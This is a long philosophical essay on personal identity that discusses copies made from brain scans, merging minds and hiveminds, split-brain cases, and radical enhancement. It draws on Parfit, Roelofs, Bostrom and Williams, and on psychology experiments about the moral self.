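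In "Lena", a story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article, courts rule that the first man to have a working brain scan can't control how other people use it. His copies, which users all over the world run as workers, have no control either. The law in the story treats him as information with many instances, which is much like what Goldwater says an uploadable mind would have to be. But if the copies are conscious, each one is also somebody doing the work, and owning the file wouldn't justify treating them however the owner liked.

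### A copy that lasts an hour

Suppose a technician starts a copy of Dave at two o'clock. The copy answers letters until three, when the technician deletes him and keeps no record of his experiences. The deletion might be a death, or it might be more like forgetting an hour.

The best case for forgetting comes from a sleeping pill that Parfit himself took, described in a passage that Speaks quotes. Someone who takes the pill stays awake for an hour but later remembers nothing of the second half. Whoever wakes up in the morning carries on from before that half-hour, so if Parfit solved a problem during it, he had to leave himself a letter. Nobody thinks that the pill kills anyone. Parfit used it to argue that his traveller with the damaged heart loses little by dying while his replica lives on. By the same reasoning, Dave's copy loses only an hour, since BioDave carries on from two o'clock.

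Unlike the copy, however, the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain. A biological theorist will say that the pill-taker survives. On this view, the deletion kills no human animal, but the copy, if he is a person at all, is someone other than Dave and is gone for good. A psychological theorist who thinks that branching creates new people should also call the deletion a death, even though the person who dies has lived for only an hour, with apparent memories of forty years.

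BioDave and his copy also exist at the same time, whereas the pill-taker and the person who wakes up don't. Speaks doubts that this matters much, because another of Parfit's cases has the same feature and isn't frightening. In that case, a student in a physics exam divides his mind between the two halves of his brain, works on a different calculation in each for ten minutes, then reunites them to write up the better result. But the student remembers both calculations, whereas nobody will remember what the deleted copy was thinking. The exam is therefore a good guide only to copies whose memories are preserved.

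On Lewis's view, the answer seems to depend on when someone asks. Before two o'clock, BioDave and his copy share the wish that at least one of them will survive, and the deletion doesn't frustrate it. After two they no longer share stages, so the copy can wish for his own survival, and the deletion at three frustrates that wish. Dave could therefore face the plan calmly in the morning, even though the copy could reasonably be terrified in the afternoon.

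*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions imply that relation R holds across branches as well as along them. If so, the deleted copy would have what matters in BioDave's survival, but that would be little comfort to a copy who wanted to pass on an idea from his last hour, which BioDave knows nothing about. The article presents this implication as a problem for Parfit and argues that his reasoning about the traveller is incoherent on his own terms.

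For someone who cares about relation R, deleting a copy is a greater loss the longer the copy has run. Losing an hour is trivial, but a copy who has run for ten years may have new friends and new aims, and deleting him would destroy far more than a pill does. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also accepts that when a traveller and his replica both exist, it makes a real difference which of them will feel a pain. If a copy has a miserable hour and is then deleted, he still suffered, even though BioDave doesn't know about it.

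In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a copy of Paul Durham wakes up in a computer and tries to shut himself down, as earlier copies have done, but finds that Durham has removed the option. The copy remembers consenting to the experiment, but he consented as a man who would still have a body afterwards. If remembering this doesn't oblige him to keep running, it is hard to see why a similar memory should oblige another copy to accept deletion at three o'clock.

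### Keeping the memories

The technician could instead write the copy's memories of the hour into BioDave's brain before deleting him. Ngo's protagonist does this with his neural lace. In Philosophy Now's *From Here to There*, a commuter works in a new body on Mars each day. In the evening, a machine uses a scan from Mars to alter the commuter's original brain on Earth, so the commuter wakes up there remembering the day's work.

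For someone who cares about relation R, this removes most of what was bad about the deletion. At one minute to three, the copy knows that someone will soon remember his thoughts and be able to act on his intentions. The pill-taker had no such assurance, so had to write a letter. Parfit thinks it implausible that three people sat the physics exam, with two of them living for only ten minutes. Similarly, a copy who ran for an hour and whose memories all returned could count as a brief division in Dave's life. This becomes harder to believe if the copy has his own body and stays away for years.

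A biological theorist won't think the transfer saves the copy. On this view, BioDave gains apparent memories of writing letters he never wrote, and in that respect he is like someone who has read an unusually vivid diary. Anyone who thinks the copy was a separate person can say much the same, unless putting the copy's memories into BioDave's brain is enough to keep the copy alive.

It also matters what the technician transfers. A summary of the hour would save the copy's conclusions but not his experience of reaching them, like the letter under Parfit's razor. Even a full set of memories might leave out a change of mind. If the copy decided during the hour to give up Dave's job, BioDave could remember the decision but feel no inclination to act on it.

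Some jobs would rule out transferring a copy's memories back to the original. Ngo's story "Lentando", as he describes it in *Book Announcement*, follows a "zero-knowledge consultant" called Liza, whose copies are due for deletion. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liza's job title suggests that clients can share secrets with a copy because it will be deleted before it can repeat them. If so, returning the copies' memories to Liza would make their deletion easier to accept, but it would also give her the secrets clients are paying to protect.

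## Merging with other minds

A technician who writes a copy's memories back into the original brain is joining two minds that were one an hour earlier. In Ngo's story, a husband and his wife, Elena, have more to reconcile when they merge, because they had separate childhoods and brought different fears and wishes to their marriage. Whether anyone stops existing in such a merger depends partly on how much the two minds come to share.

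### What two minds can share

Simple links between brains share information as speech does, by sending signals from one person to another. In 2013 Rajesh Rao, a researcher at the University of Washington, watched a video game while wearing a cap of electrodes. His brain signals went over the internet to a magnetic coil above the motor cortex of his colleague Andrea Stocco, whose finger then tapped a key that fired a cannon in the game. The novelist Steve Toutonghi describes the experiment in an essay for Literary Hub and asks whether it should change our idea of what a person is. The experiment gives little reason to change that idea, since the link only carried a command from one man to the other.

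Sharing an experience would be a closer connection, but "the same experience" is ambiguous. In a review of the philosopher Luke Roelofs's book *Combining Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2021) compares it to "the same car". Two colleagues may take the same car to work because each owns a 2009 Honda Accord, or because they travel together. Similarly, two linked people might have exactly similar pains, or they might both feel a single pain.

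The philosopher William Hirstein thinks one person could experience another's conscious states. According to Closer To Truth's *Hirstein's Mindmelding*, he imagines connecting the control network of one brain to the sensory areas of another. Roelofs (2015), in an earlier thesis also called *Combining Minds*, denies that people with separate brains could share a single experience. A signal between them can go wrong on the way, and whatever it causes in the second brain is that person's own experience.

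Two people would have a single point of view only if everything either of them sees, remembers or wants were available together when they decide what to do. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes rational unity (of beliefs, aims and plans) from phenomenological unity (of experience). A couple or a company can have a good deal of rational unity without any phenomenological unity.

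Two people can share information or experiences and both continue to exist. But if their minds merge into a single point of view, there seems to be one person where there used to be two.

### Two people into one

Ngo uses "ze" for the being formed when the man and Elena merge. If each of them is identical to ze, then the man is Elena, because identity is transitive. But he wasn't Elena when he married her. If only one of them is ze, nothing in the story determines which one.

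Merging is also a problem for the closest-continuer theory, because the merged person is the only candidate to continue either of the two original people. The theory would identify both of them with the merged person, so it needs an extra clause about which of them is closest to that person. Lewis's theory works better here because it allows two people to share later stages as easily as early ones, so both can survive.

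Parfit used fusion to argue that what matters in survival comes in degrees. In a 1971 article, he imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious, so that only one person wakes up. This person can seem to remember both lives in full. If the two were a couple, for example, the person could seem to remember their first date from both sides. Parfit calls such states quasi-memories, because they come from someone's experience in the way memories do, but not necessarily from the experience of the person who has them.

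Characters are harder to combine than memories. Parfit likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while the person he fuses with likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The resulting person can have both tastes and make both trips. But Parfit hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other person loves red hair and always votes Conservative. Opposite attitudes of equal strength cancel out, so the resulting person doesn't care about hair colour and could vote either way. If one attitude is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

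Suppose Ana and Ben rate the strength of their commitments out of ten before they fuse. When two commitments conflict, the simplest rule is to subtract the lower rating from the higher.

| Commitments | Ana | Ben | Fused person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's promise to care for her father at home; Ben's plan to emigrate | 9 | 6 | 3, for staying |
| Ana's pacifism; Ben's belief in military service | 8 | 8 | 0 |
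| Ana's cello playing | 5 | – | 5 |
| Ben's study of Welsh | – | 4 | 4 |

Ana's commitments total 22, of which 8 survive, or 36%. Ben keeps 4 of his 18, or 22%. Fusion can therefore preserve one partner better than the other, even if both keep all their memories. If it averaged every trait instead, even the cello and Welsh skills would be halved. The percentages also don't measure the effect on Ana's father, who now depends on someone who remembers the promise but is only mildly inclined to keep it.

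Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. He points out that many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would regard such changes as death. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

The comparison with treatment works best when people choose what to lose. A patient may ask a therapist to cure a fear of flying, whereas Ana loses her pacifism because Ben happens to disagree with it. People could lose less by choosing a partner who is more like them, and someone who merged with a copy of themselves made an hour earlier would lose almost nothing.

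### Joining two brains step by step

The two people in Parfit's case are unconscious when they fuse. Roelofs imagines a slower procedure, in which Martian scientists put electrodes into two people's brains. When certain circuits fire in one brain, a radio signal stimulates the other. Over months or years, the links multiply until the two brains are as closely connected as the two halves of one brain.

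At first the participants have to learn what each other's signals mean, much as they would learn a language. They may also learn to hide their thoughts, which Roelofs calls developing a "poker brain". Later it gets hard to say who did what. If one of them decides to picture a yellow flamingo, the other, who is better at visualising, may supply the image so quickly that the first feels they imagined it alone. Deciding alone also gets harder, because people have to be open to their passing thoughts to find out what they really want, and many of these thoughts now come from the other participant.

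Roelofs describes four possible results:

- **Merging:** one mind controls both bodies and recognisably continues both people.
- **Domination:** one mind controls both bodies but continues only one of the two people.
- **Dissociation:** two separate minds remain, because the participants have built up psychological barriers.
- **Dissolution:** the process is so traumatic that neither person is recognisable afterwards.

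The result of merging minds depends partly on the participants' temperaments and how much they trust each other. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu also list psychological domination as a possible harm of linking brains.

One reader asked which of the spouses in Ngo's story had "spiritually died", and seems to have suspected that one had dominated the other. Ngo answered that AI gives the couple most of the skill they need to merge without destroying each other.

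Skill might well prevent domination, but it wouldn't make conflicting commitments compatible. Ngo shows the couple working through the man's shame about his lonely past and the woman's fear of abandonment, feelings that neither would want to keep. He never shows them disagreeing about something both care about deeply, as Ana and Ben do.

Roelofs argues that if the merger succeeds, both participants survive as parts of the new person. Neither is identical with that person, so the merger doesn't violate the transitivity of identity. Each brain still does the same kind of thing as before, and there is no particular moment at which either participant's consciousness could have ended.

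This view requires minds that have other minds as parts. iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* traces resistance to this idea back to Plotinus, and describes how later philosophers, including Descartes, argued that the mind must be indivisible and therefore immaterial. But Schwitzgebel points out that if minds can't have other minds as parts, it is also hard to explain how two minds could gradually become one. Either the number of minds drops suddenly when the scientists add one tiny connection, or there is a stage with something like one and a half minds. Roelofs prefers the view that every electron and every collection of things already has experiences of some kind. Schwitzgebel finds this too bizarre to accept, though he thinks every well-developed theory of consciousness is bizarre in some way.

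Even someone who accepts Roelofs's view may find little comfort in it. After a successful merger, each participant shows no more independent thought than a conscious part of an ordinary brain. If half of a person's brain has its own mind, the person has never noticed it, and few people would look forward to surviving as a mind like that.

### Split-brain patients and the Hogan twins

Separating the halves of an epilepsy patient's brain is something like the reverse of the Martian experiment. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of connecting fibres, and in some patients the smaller connections too, according to *Split-Brain*. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe merging two minds as a "reverse split-brain operation".

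Researchers disagree about what split-brain surgery does to consciousness. Under the theory in Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the surgery splits one conscious system into two, each with its own private experience. But *Hemispheric disparity theory* reports that patients mostly describe a unified experience. In some patients, one hand reaches for clothes they don't want to wear. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that even these patients complain of a disobedient hand and don't describe a second personality taking control.

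These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because they usually come from the half of the brain that controls speech. A second mind in the other half might be unable to complain. The operation also leaves deeper connections intact, through which the halves probably still share emotional arousal. Split-brain cases show that cutting connections reduces what the two halves share, but not that two people existed before the operation or that joining two adult brains would make one person.

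Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, are more like two linked people than one. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the rest of the brain. In a conversation reported by Mind Matters (2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that two joined brains would have a single conscious mind. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, who believes in an immaterial soul, replied that the twins share vision from each other's eyes, sensations on each other's skin and many emotions, but are "very different people".

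If Egnor is right about the twins, two people can share a lot of sensation without becoming one person. But the bridge between their thalami is a much smaller connection than the one between the halves of an ordinary brain, so Koch could still be right about brains that are joined more fully. The twins have also been joined since before birth, so their case can't show what would happen to two adults who linked their brains.

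It is also unclear whether a touch on Krista's skin causes one experience that both twins have or a separate experience in each. Schwitzgebel suggests that the twins may be overlapping subjects who share part of a brain. Roelofs allows that a single experience could belong to two subjects who overlap in this way.

### Group minds

In Toutonghi's novel *Join*, a small group of people can merge into a single awareness with several bodies. Ngo's hivemind is looser, because its members keep their individual identities.

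Theories of identity give different counts of the people in a group like Toutonghi's. If five people join, a psychological theorist may count one person, while an animalist counts five, all thinking in unison. Roelofs points out that even animalists might count one if the links also connected the brainstems, which regulate breathing, heartbeat and sleep, because the bodies would then work as a single organism. Toutonghi writes that his joined individuals have to think about mortality in new ways. When one of the five bodies dies, the animalist counts the death of a person, while the psychological theorist may count an injury to the one person who survives.

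If opposite commitments cancel out, as in Parfit's account, merging with a large group is worse for people with unusual views. Ana wins one of her conflicts with Ben, but if she merged with a thousand people who wanted to emigrate, her promise to her father would hardly affect the result.

Danaher and Petersen define a hivemind in the broad sense as a group whose members together form a further agent with some moral significance. They think we already belong to minor hiveminds of this kind. In the narrow sense, the members have "dissolved" into the group and nobody could recover them as separate individuals. They regard the difference as one of degree. They argue that even a narrow hivemind could be desirable, because it would remove the mental barriers that limit intimacy, help people solve problems too big for one mind, and leave no separate self for anyone to favour.

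One objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that a broad hivemind can leave its members some separateness, and they doubt that intimacy requires it. Another objection comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that the individual is the basic kind of agent because the drives in a human body have to settle on one plan of action. Danaher and Petersen answer that technology could remove this practical need by linking bodies together.

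They also consider whether joining a hivemind is like becoming a slave, which nobody can legitimately consent to. They reply that a slave loses their freedom but still has a self, whereas someone who dissolves into a group no longer has a separate self. They think dissolving into a group is more like voluntary euthanasia, and suggest that people try milder forms of hivemind before doing anything irreversible.

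The comparison with euthanasia may answer the objection about consent, but it makes another of Danaher and Petersen's arguments harder to accept. They suggest that joining a collective could be a practical way to live longer, since companies can long outlive their founders. However, a company's survival doesn't extend its founder's life. They note that some parts of a member's mind, including aspects of their sentience, would continue within the group, but unless the member also survives, only the group lives longer.

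### Undoing a merger

At the end of Ngo's story the hivemind splits into its original members, so it was never a hivemind in the narrow sense. The split shows that the information needed to produce the members survived, but it doesn't show that the members existed all along. The teletransporter likewise preserves the information needed to produce someone who remembers the traveller's life, even though it destroys the traveller's body.

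The split also separates the couple, who had merged into one being before joining the hivemind. The man comes out alone in his own mind and thinks of Elena as someone else, so something must have sorted the merged being's wishes into his and hers. If those wishes had cancelled out as Ana's and Ben's did, sorting them would be impossible without a record. For example, the fused person's 3 for staying with Ana's father could have come from 9 minus 6 or from 5 minus 2. So either the couple's conflicting wishes never cancelled out, or the split used stored information about what each of them had been like.

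If both sets of wishes remained active, he and Elena may have survived as parts of ze, and their second wedding was closer to an ordinary marriage than to Parfit's fusion. If the split used a record, a wide psychological theorist can say that the man has returned after an absence, because his earlier mind helped cause his present one. A narrow theorist will say that a record is the wrong kind of cause, so the man is somebody new.

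Even if he is the same person, the merger has changed him. He remembers decades of shared thought and finds it strange to be alone. A "trial fusion" could change people in a similar way, so whoever decided afterwards whether to merge for good might want different things from the person who agreed to the trial.

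## Enhancement, long life and changed values

Someone who never merges with anyone may also end up wanting different things from what they wanted when they agreed to the first upgrade. Suppose they survive every operation, whichever theory of identity is correct. They might live for centuries, think far faster than any human and no longer care about the things they once lived for. The original person can accept that this later being will be them and still ask why they should look forward to its life.

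### How direct links fade

Psychological connectedness can fade while continuity lasts. Suppose a person keeps 95% of their remaining direct psychological links to any earlier day each year. The figure is invented, since nobody knows how to count such links. After *n* years the share left is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% after 13 years and 8% after 50. Continuity never breaks, because each year is still closely connected to the next.

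At that rate, a person is strongly connected to their self of 13 years ago but not of 14 years ago. Parfit's test of strong connectedness requires half the usual day-to-day links. A woman of 70 would have only 8% of her links to herself at 20, which seems too low because people go over some memories all their lives and a temperament may hardly change. The table therefore adds two other invented patterns.

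| Years | 95% kept each year | A fifth never fade; 95% of the rest kept each year | 99% kept each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51% | 61% | 88% |
| 50 | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 20% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 20% | 13% |

Slow fading preserves the most over a normal lifetime, but a small permanent core preserves more over two centuries. Someone planning a very long life might therefore do better to protect a few central memories and aims than to slow down forgetting in general.

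Enhancement could make links fade faster. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of cognitive architecture if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity from each stage to the next. Suppose someone has ten upgrades in a year, and each preserves 90% of the direct links. No single upgrade changes the person much, but only 35% of the links remain at the end, about as many as remain after 20 years at the 95% rate. Chalmers's condition requires continuity between successive stages, but it doesn't limit how different the last stage can be from the first.

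The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the memories and intentions connecting its distant stages would fade. He thinks people have a self-interested reason to care about a future stage of their life only if memories and intentions link it to the present. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, that old people often remember early adulthood well, and that better memory technology would remove the problem. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

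Better memory would prevent forgetting, but a person's aims could still change. Someone could remember every day of a 300-year project and no longer want to finish it.

### Reasons to care about a distant self

One reason to care about a future self doesn't depend on memories or aims. In a 1970 article, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined telling someone that they will be tortured tomorrow, but will first lose their memories and character. Most people would find no comfort in that loss, and might be more frightened because of it. If they are right, a person has reason to fear a posthuman's pain, and presumably to look forward to its pleasures, simply because the posthuman will be them.

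Chalmers suspects that the special concern people have for their own future selves assumes a deep fact about who survives. A moderate view like Parfit's holds that even without such a fact, continuity and connectedness give a person some reason to care. Chalmers leans toward a more extreme view, on which they give no reason for this special concern. He thinks people care about memory and continuity because they take them as signs of a deeper kind of survival, so if there is no deeper survival, the reason disappears. He admits that he finds the concern impossible to abandon, and notes that people can have other reasons to care about future selves, such as wanting their current projects to succeed.

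*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* makes a similar point against people who want to become posthuman. Their usual reason is to survive into a better future, and they usually defend uploading by saying that a person is just a psychological or physical pattern. But the article follows Parfit in arguing that personal survival matters only if this view of persons is false. A transhumanist could answer that they want their projects to continue. In that case, a successor who remembers everything but has dropped the projects may matter less to them than a stranger who takes the projects up.

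Williams thought nobody could have good reason to want to live forever. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks she has run out of categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A wish to finish a novel can be categorical, but a wish to avoid toothache isn't, because it matters only to someone who will be alive anyway.

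Williams argues that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still the person who wanted it, and if it offers something to the aims they had when they wanted it. He thinks someone whose character stays fixed will eventually be bored, because everything that could mean anything to a person with that character will have happened. Someone whose character keeps changing may never be bored, but their later life may no longer serve the aims that made them want to survive.

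The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that people can enjoy some pleasures, such as music, good food and friendship, again and again if they leave time in between. Williams's argument is also weaker against very long lives than against endless ones, since even someone whose character never changed might take ten thousand years to run out of interests. Bostrom agrees that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive without continued mental growth. But people can grow without abandoning their earlier aims. A birdwatcher may take up ecology because she loves birds, and later mathematics because the ecology requires it. If she ends up indifferent to birds, she can still explain each change by what she cared about at the time, although that explanation may not console her earlier self, who loved birds.

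### When values change

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because his socialist ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that can be cancelled only with his wife's consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to cancel the document. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, the philosopher Kevin Tobia points out that Parfit doesn't claim the young and the old Russian are numerically different people. But the wife may feel that her husband can't release her from her promise to the young man.

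The older Russian presumably remembers signing the document and why he did it, so perfect memory wouldn't solve the problem. A person facing enhancement could copy his method and have some of their values locked in place by engineers. This would protect their mistakes as well as their aims. The older man may have changed his mind because he got lazy and greedy, or because he learned something about farming, and a lock would prevent either change.

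Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts moderate enhancement, argues against radical enhancement, which takes human abilities far beyond their present range. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he claims that value is partly relative to species, so experiences that humans are right to value may have no value for posthumans. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he adds that a large enough change in someone's abilities causes and justifies a change in how they judge their experiences and achievements. For example, a woman who trained for years to run a marathon in four hours may receive an upgrade that lets her run one in 20 minutes. She then has good reason to think her old achievement trivial, and little reason to keep running with her friends.

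Bostrom discusses a similar objection, that becoming posthuman can't be good for a human, just as becoming a rhododendron wouldn't be good for a clover. He replies that what is good for people, unlike plants, depends partly on what they are interested in. Humans have a reason to sleep, but this isn't a reason to avoid becoming a posthuman who doesn't need sleep. The reply works well for needs but less well for the runner, who values running with her friends rather than merely needing it.

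Bostrom allows that some commitments give people a reason not to change. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to his wife and she very much wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman may be bad for him overall. Bostrom thinks such cases are unusual, and that posthumans could keep most human commitments, often more reliably than humans do.

Bostrom's most general reply to worries about identity is that growing up is also a large change. Adults have far greater cognitive capacities than infants and very different emotions. If a standard of identity is loose enough for people to survive growing up, it should also allow them to survive becoming posthuman. If it is so strict that growing up breaks identity, breaking identity in that sense isn't a misfortune. He adds that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to.

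This argument shows that a change isn't bad just because it is huge. But an infant has no career, marriage or political ideals to lose, whereas Agar's objection and Parfit's Russian both concern values that an adult already has. Growing up is therefore a better model for gaining capacities than for losing commitments.

Bostrom thinks the case for preserving identity is strongest when a change meets these conditions:

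- It adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually.
- The person chooses each step freely and competently.
- They can still use their old capacities from time to time.
- They keep their memories and many of their basic desires.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits their life story and their idea of themselves.

He doesn't require all of these, because people also migrate, change careers and convert to new religions. Even his own cheerful example makes one of them harder to meet. As the person gets smarter, they stop spending weekends in the pub with their old friends and find new ones who can discuss more significant things than football.

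### Whether a later self's approval is evidence

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make some important choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most. Her main example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. A human can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one would also change the preferences they are deciding with. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

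Critics such as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reply that people don't need to imagine an outcome if they have evidence about how it turned out for others like them. Would-be parents can consult millions of parents, but the first person to become posthuman would have nobody to ask. Later candidates could ask those who went first, just as the human can ask the vampires, but they would need to know how much that testimony is worth as evidence.

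Bostrom relies on the testimony of people who already have a high capacity. He assumes they are generally better judges of its value than people without it, and he observes that they often want even more of it. He infers that capacities beyond the human range would probably be worth having too. He acknowledges in a footnote that people who became very good at something only through great effort may have been unusually keen on it from the start, so their enthusiasm may not come from knowing more about it.

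A further problem is that an upgrade can alter the person who later judges it. Approval is evidence that an upgrade is good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an upgrade is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 95% of users would approve of a good one and 30% of a bad one. One user's approval then raises the probability that the upgrade is good from 50% to 76% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30)). If the upgrade also makes people contented, so that 90% would approve even of a bad one, approval raises the probability only to 51%. The heroine of Stiegler's story stops worrying about each device after using it, so her approval may be weak evidence for the same reason.

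Users' approval of an upgrade is stronger evidence in its favor if users sometimes express regret, because this shows that the upgrade leaves them able to regret it. Their approval is also stronger evidence if they can give reasons that an unenhanced person can check, such as having kept their friends or cured a disease. Reversing the upgrade and asking again would be a less decisive test than it seems, because the person might no longer understand what they had lost.

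Even sincere, well-informed approval may not show that a choice was right. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that a teenager who has a baby may love the child and be glad she had it, although she had good reason to wait. Similarly, a posthuman could love its new friends and projects and be glad to have them, even if it had good reason not to become posthuman.

The original person's disapproval isn't decisive either. Bostrom compares humans to children who can't see why adults care so much about romantic love. He also mentions a theory that something is valuable for a person if they would value it when perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. But humans may lack the brain structures to feel a posthuman emotion. To become acquainted with it, they might have to undergo the change they are trying to evaluate, and then the original person would no longer be the one judging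 it.

### What people think makes someone the same person

Psychologists have asked which changes make ordinary people doubt that someone is still the same person. In the first of five experiments in *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car crash in 2049. Each participant read one of five versions and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if nothing else changed, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience, the only version in which participants disagreed on average.

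Two of the other experiments used a scale from 0% (no effect on who someone is) to 100% (a complete change). In one, 209 people rated pills that each removed a single trait. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his "true self".

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 61% | 62% |
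| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition | – | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

In the remaining two experiments, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body (318 people) and which would survive reincarnation (118 people). Moral traits again came first, whether or not participants believed in souls or reincarnation. According to FORRT's *The essential moral self* page, Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the work in 2025.

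The experiment about the old friend included some mild enhancements. Participants scored sharper night vision at 19%, better multitasking at 32%, more vivid memories at 38% and better planning at 39%, compared with 71% for becoming cruel. This suggests that people would readily accept a cleverer friend as the same person if he stayed kind, though none of these improvements is close to a posthuman capacity.

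Findings on real illness are similar. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' partners, whom they found through online support groups. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), which often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (58), which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The three diseases impaired daily life to a similar degree, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

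Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed a different person, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language problems had a small effect (0.15) and memory loss had no detectable effect. The result for memory is less secure among the Alzheimer's patients alone, where the coefficient was 0.28. This wasn't statistically significant in a group of 114, but it is too large to dismiss.

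The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Tobia (2015) used the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and whose friends reportedly called him "no longer Gage". In one version a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. Participants read two opposing views on whether he was still the same person and marked which they agreed with on a seven-point scale. They were more likely to say he was the same person if he had improved. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports that direction also affects people's judgments about ethical questions in neuroscience.

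Tobia thinks the same effect may partly explain the force of Parfit's Russian example, because many readers see the man's loss of his ideals as a decline. For another experiment, Tobia wrote a version in which the young man starts out with anti-socialist ideals. A reader who thinks the wife must keep her promise in one version but not the other is judging the ideals rather than how much the man has changed. Ngo's protagonist gets kinder and happier as he becomes posthuman, so readers may more readily accept that he has survived than if the same steps had made him cruel.

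### Similarity or identity

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many of these experiments measure similarity, not numerical identity. If Jim loses his conscience, people may say he is a different person, but they don't think he can stop paying his debts or needs a new passport. Urminsky and Bartels give the example of someone who says both "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any inconsistency. In Lithuanian, *tas pats* means numerically the same and *toks pats* means similar. When the researchers Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made this difference explicit, Lithuanian speakers were more likely to agree that someone who had lost their memories was still the same person.

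In a published reply, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) maintain that people do think moral goodness defines a person, and that someone who loses it is no longer the same person. Joshua Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, suggests that "same person" has two senses. Someone who works in a laboratory but doesn't care about evidence is a scientist in one sense but not in another. Jim could likewise be the same person in the sense that matters to his bank but not in the sense that matters to his wife.

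Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) tried to answer the objection by asking about duties in *The moral self and moral duties*. People owe special duties to their mother however much she changes, so a weaker sense of duty might show that they no longer think she is their mother. Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. In some versions, both patients also lost their memories or their consciences. Participants said which patient, if either, was their loved one. The first group (290 people) then chose which patient to save with a single dose of medicine, and the second (288 people) chose which to care for at home. The table shows how many answered "neither".

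| Further change | Study 1: neither is my loved one | Study 1: save neither | Study 2: neither is my loved one | Study 2: care for neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| Lost memories | 32% | 5% | 31% | 28% |
| Lost conscience | 40% | 23% | 33% | 32% |

The first study seems to support a link between duty and identity, but the results for memory loss don't fit it well. Nearly a third of participants said that neither patient without memories was their loved one, yet only 5% would save neither. Those who refused to save a patient without a conscience may simply have thought such a person dangerous. In the second study, loss of conscience had no reliable effect on judgments of identity, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

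Schwenkler and colleagues revisited the experiments about Phineas and Jim in two preregistered studies, reported in *One—But Not the Same*. They looked at how people use names and pronouns to track a person through a story, instead of asking about "the same person". By this measure, neither the direction of a moral change nor the loss of a conscience had a detectable effect on judgments of identity.

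Starmans and Bloom's objection is therefore a good one, and we can learn little from these experiments about what ordinary people think it takes to survive. We may learn more about what makes a survivor worth caring about, because similarity could matter a great deal to that. But in most of the experiments, participants were asked about other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing all one's memories might seem a greater loss to the person who loses them than to friends, who can still love someone who has forgotten them.

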